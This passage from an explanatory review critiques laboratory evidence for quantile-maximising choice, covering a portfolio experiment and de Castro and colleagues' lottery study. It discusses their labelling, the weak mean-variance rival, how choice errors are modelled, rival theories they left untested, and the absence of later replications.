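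The experiment can't establish this because it didn't show the same assets in a clear format to some students and in a confusing format to others. Instead, the researchers called a pair of ranges "clear" if they thought the two were easy to tell apart. Their example of very different ranges is $2–20 against $0–20, and their example of similar ranges is $12–20 against $0–20, although the first pair overlaps much more. The explanation depends on these labels, which may be the wrong way round.

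Another result counts against the explanation. An asset paying $18–38 almost always pays more than one paying $0–20, because the ranges barely overlap. The quantile rule puts all the tokens in the better asset, but students put some in the other one. The researchers report that this was more noticeable when the ranges were further apart, which is the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

### A weak rival

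The mean-variance rule was also a poor approximation of expected utility. The two agree when returns are normal and absolute risk aversion is constant, but these returns were uniform. At the average γ of 4.74, the rule gives the $0–20 asset a score of about −69 and so ranks it below a sure zero, which no increasing utility function would do because the asset never pays less than zero.

The estimate of γ = 4.74 can predict choices badly. By the study's own formula, an investor with this γ would put 95 per cent of the tokens in a sure $2 and 5 per cent in the $0–20 asset. The researchers note that γ must be below one third to explain what most students did.

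Expected utility can explain those choices much better. An investor with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.2 is quite cautious, valuing the $0–20 asset at about $7 although its mean is $10, but would still put everything in it when the alternative is a sure $2 or an asset paying $0–2. Some of the quantile rule's best results may therefore show only that the mean-variance rule failed.

### Choice errors and missing competitors

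People sometimes choose differently when they face the same decision twice, so a model fitted to their choices must account for mistakes. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that researchers can't test expected utility on variable choices without assumptions that restrict how those choices vary. A test's result can therefore depend on which assumptions they make.

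In the lottery experiment, the probability of choosing B rises with the difference between the two lotteries' quantiles or expected utilities. De Castro and colleagues fixed the amount of noise in advance instead of estimating it for each student. Tripling the noise, from the lowest setting to the highest, raised the average k from 0.73 to 0.97 but the average τ only from 0.41 to 0.43. The stability of τ is an advantage, but the change in k means the estimates of risk aversion partly reflect the assumed amount of noise.

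The error model also suits the quantile rule poorly. It implies that a student with τ = 0.42 makes mistakes as often when q is 0 as when q is 0.4, because the difference between the quantiles is the same. But q = 0.4 is much closer to the point where the student would switch. A model in which τ varies slightly from one choice to the next would capture this.

The portfolio study has no explicit model of errors. It assumes that students don't systematically round their answers, but people dividing 100 tokens may well favour round numbers or an even split. These habits pull allocations away from zero and 100, which makes the quantile rule fit worse in tasks where it predicts an extreme. The study's tally of which rule came closer is also biased against the quantile rule, because it counts ties as failures of that rule.

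Neither experiment tested rank-dependent utility or prospect theory. A student who gives extra weight to some probabilities, as rank-dependent utility allows, could look like a partial quantile maximiser. De Castro and colleagues expect a model with both probability weighting and a curved u to fit the lottery choices better than expected utility, though with more parameters. Even that model might not fit well enough, because McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found patterns of choice that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

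### Later tests

We found no replication or critical retest of either experiment from 2023 to 2026. The economics index IDEAS lists later papers that cite de Castro and colleagues' lottery study, but no title indicates a new laboratory test of the quantile rule. Most of these papers develop the theory or apply it to consumption and saving. Liu and colleagues' estimate from US data doesn't test individual behaviour either, because their method assumes that a single representative consumer follows the quantile rule.

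The evidence on individual behaviour comes from 132 sets of answers by students at one university, for stakes of a few dollars. De Castro and colleagues doubt that many people would maximise the same quantile if the top prize were $1 million instead of $10. Neither experiment included a rare, ruinous loss, the case in which the two rules differ most for an investor with a low τ.
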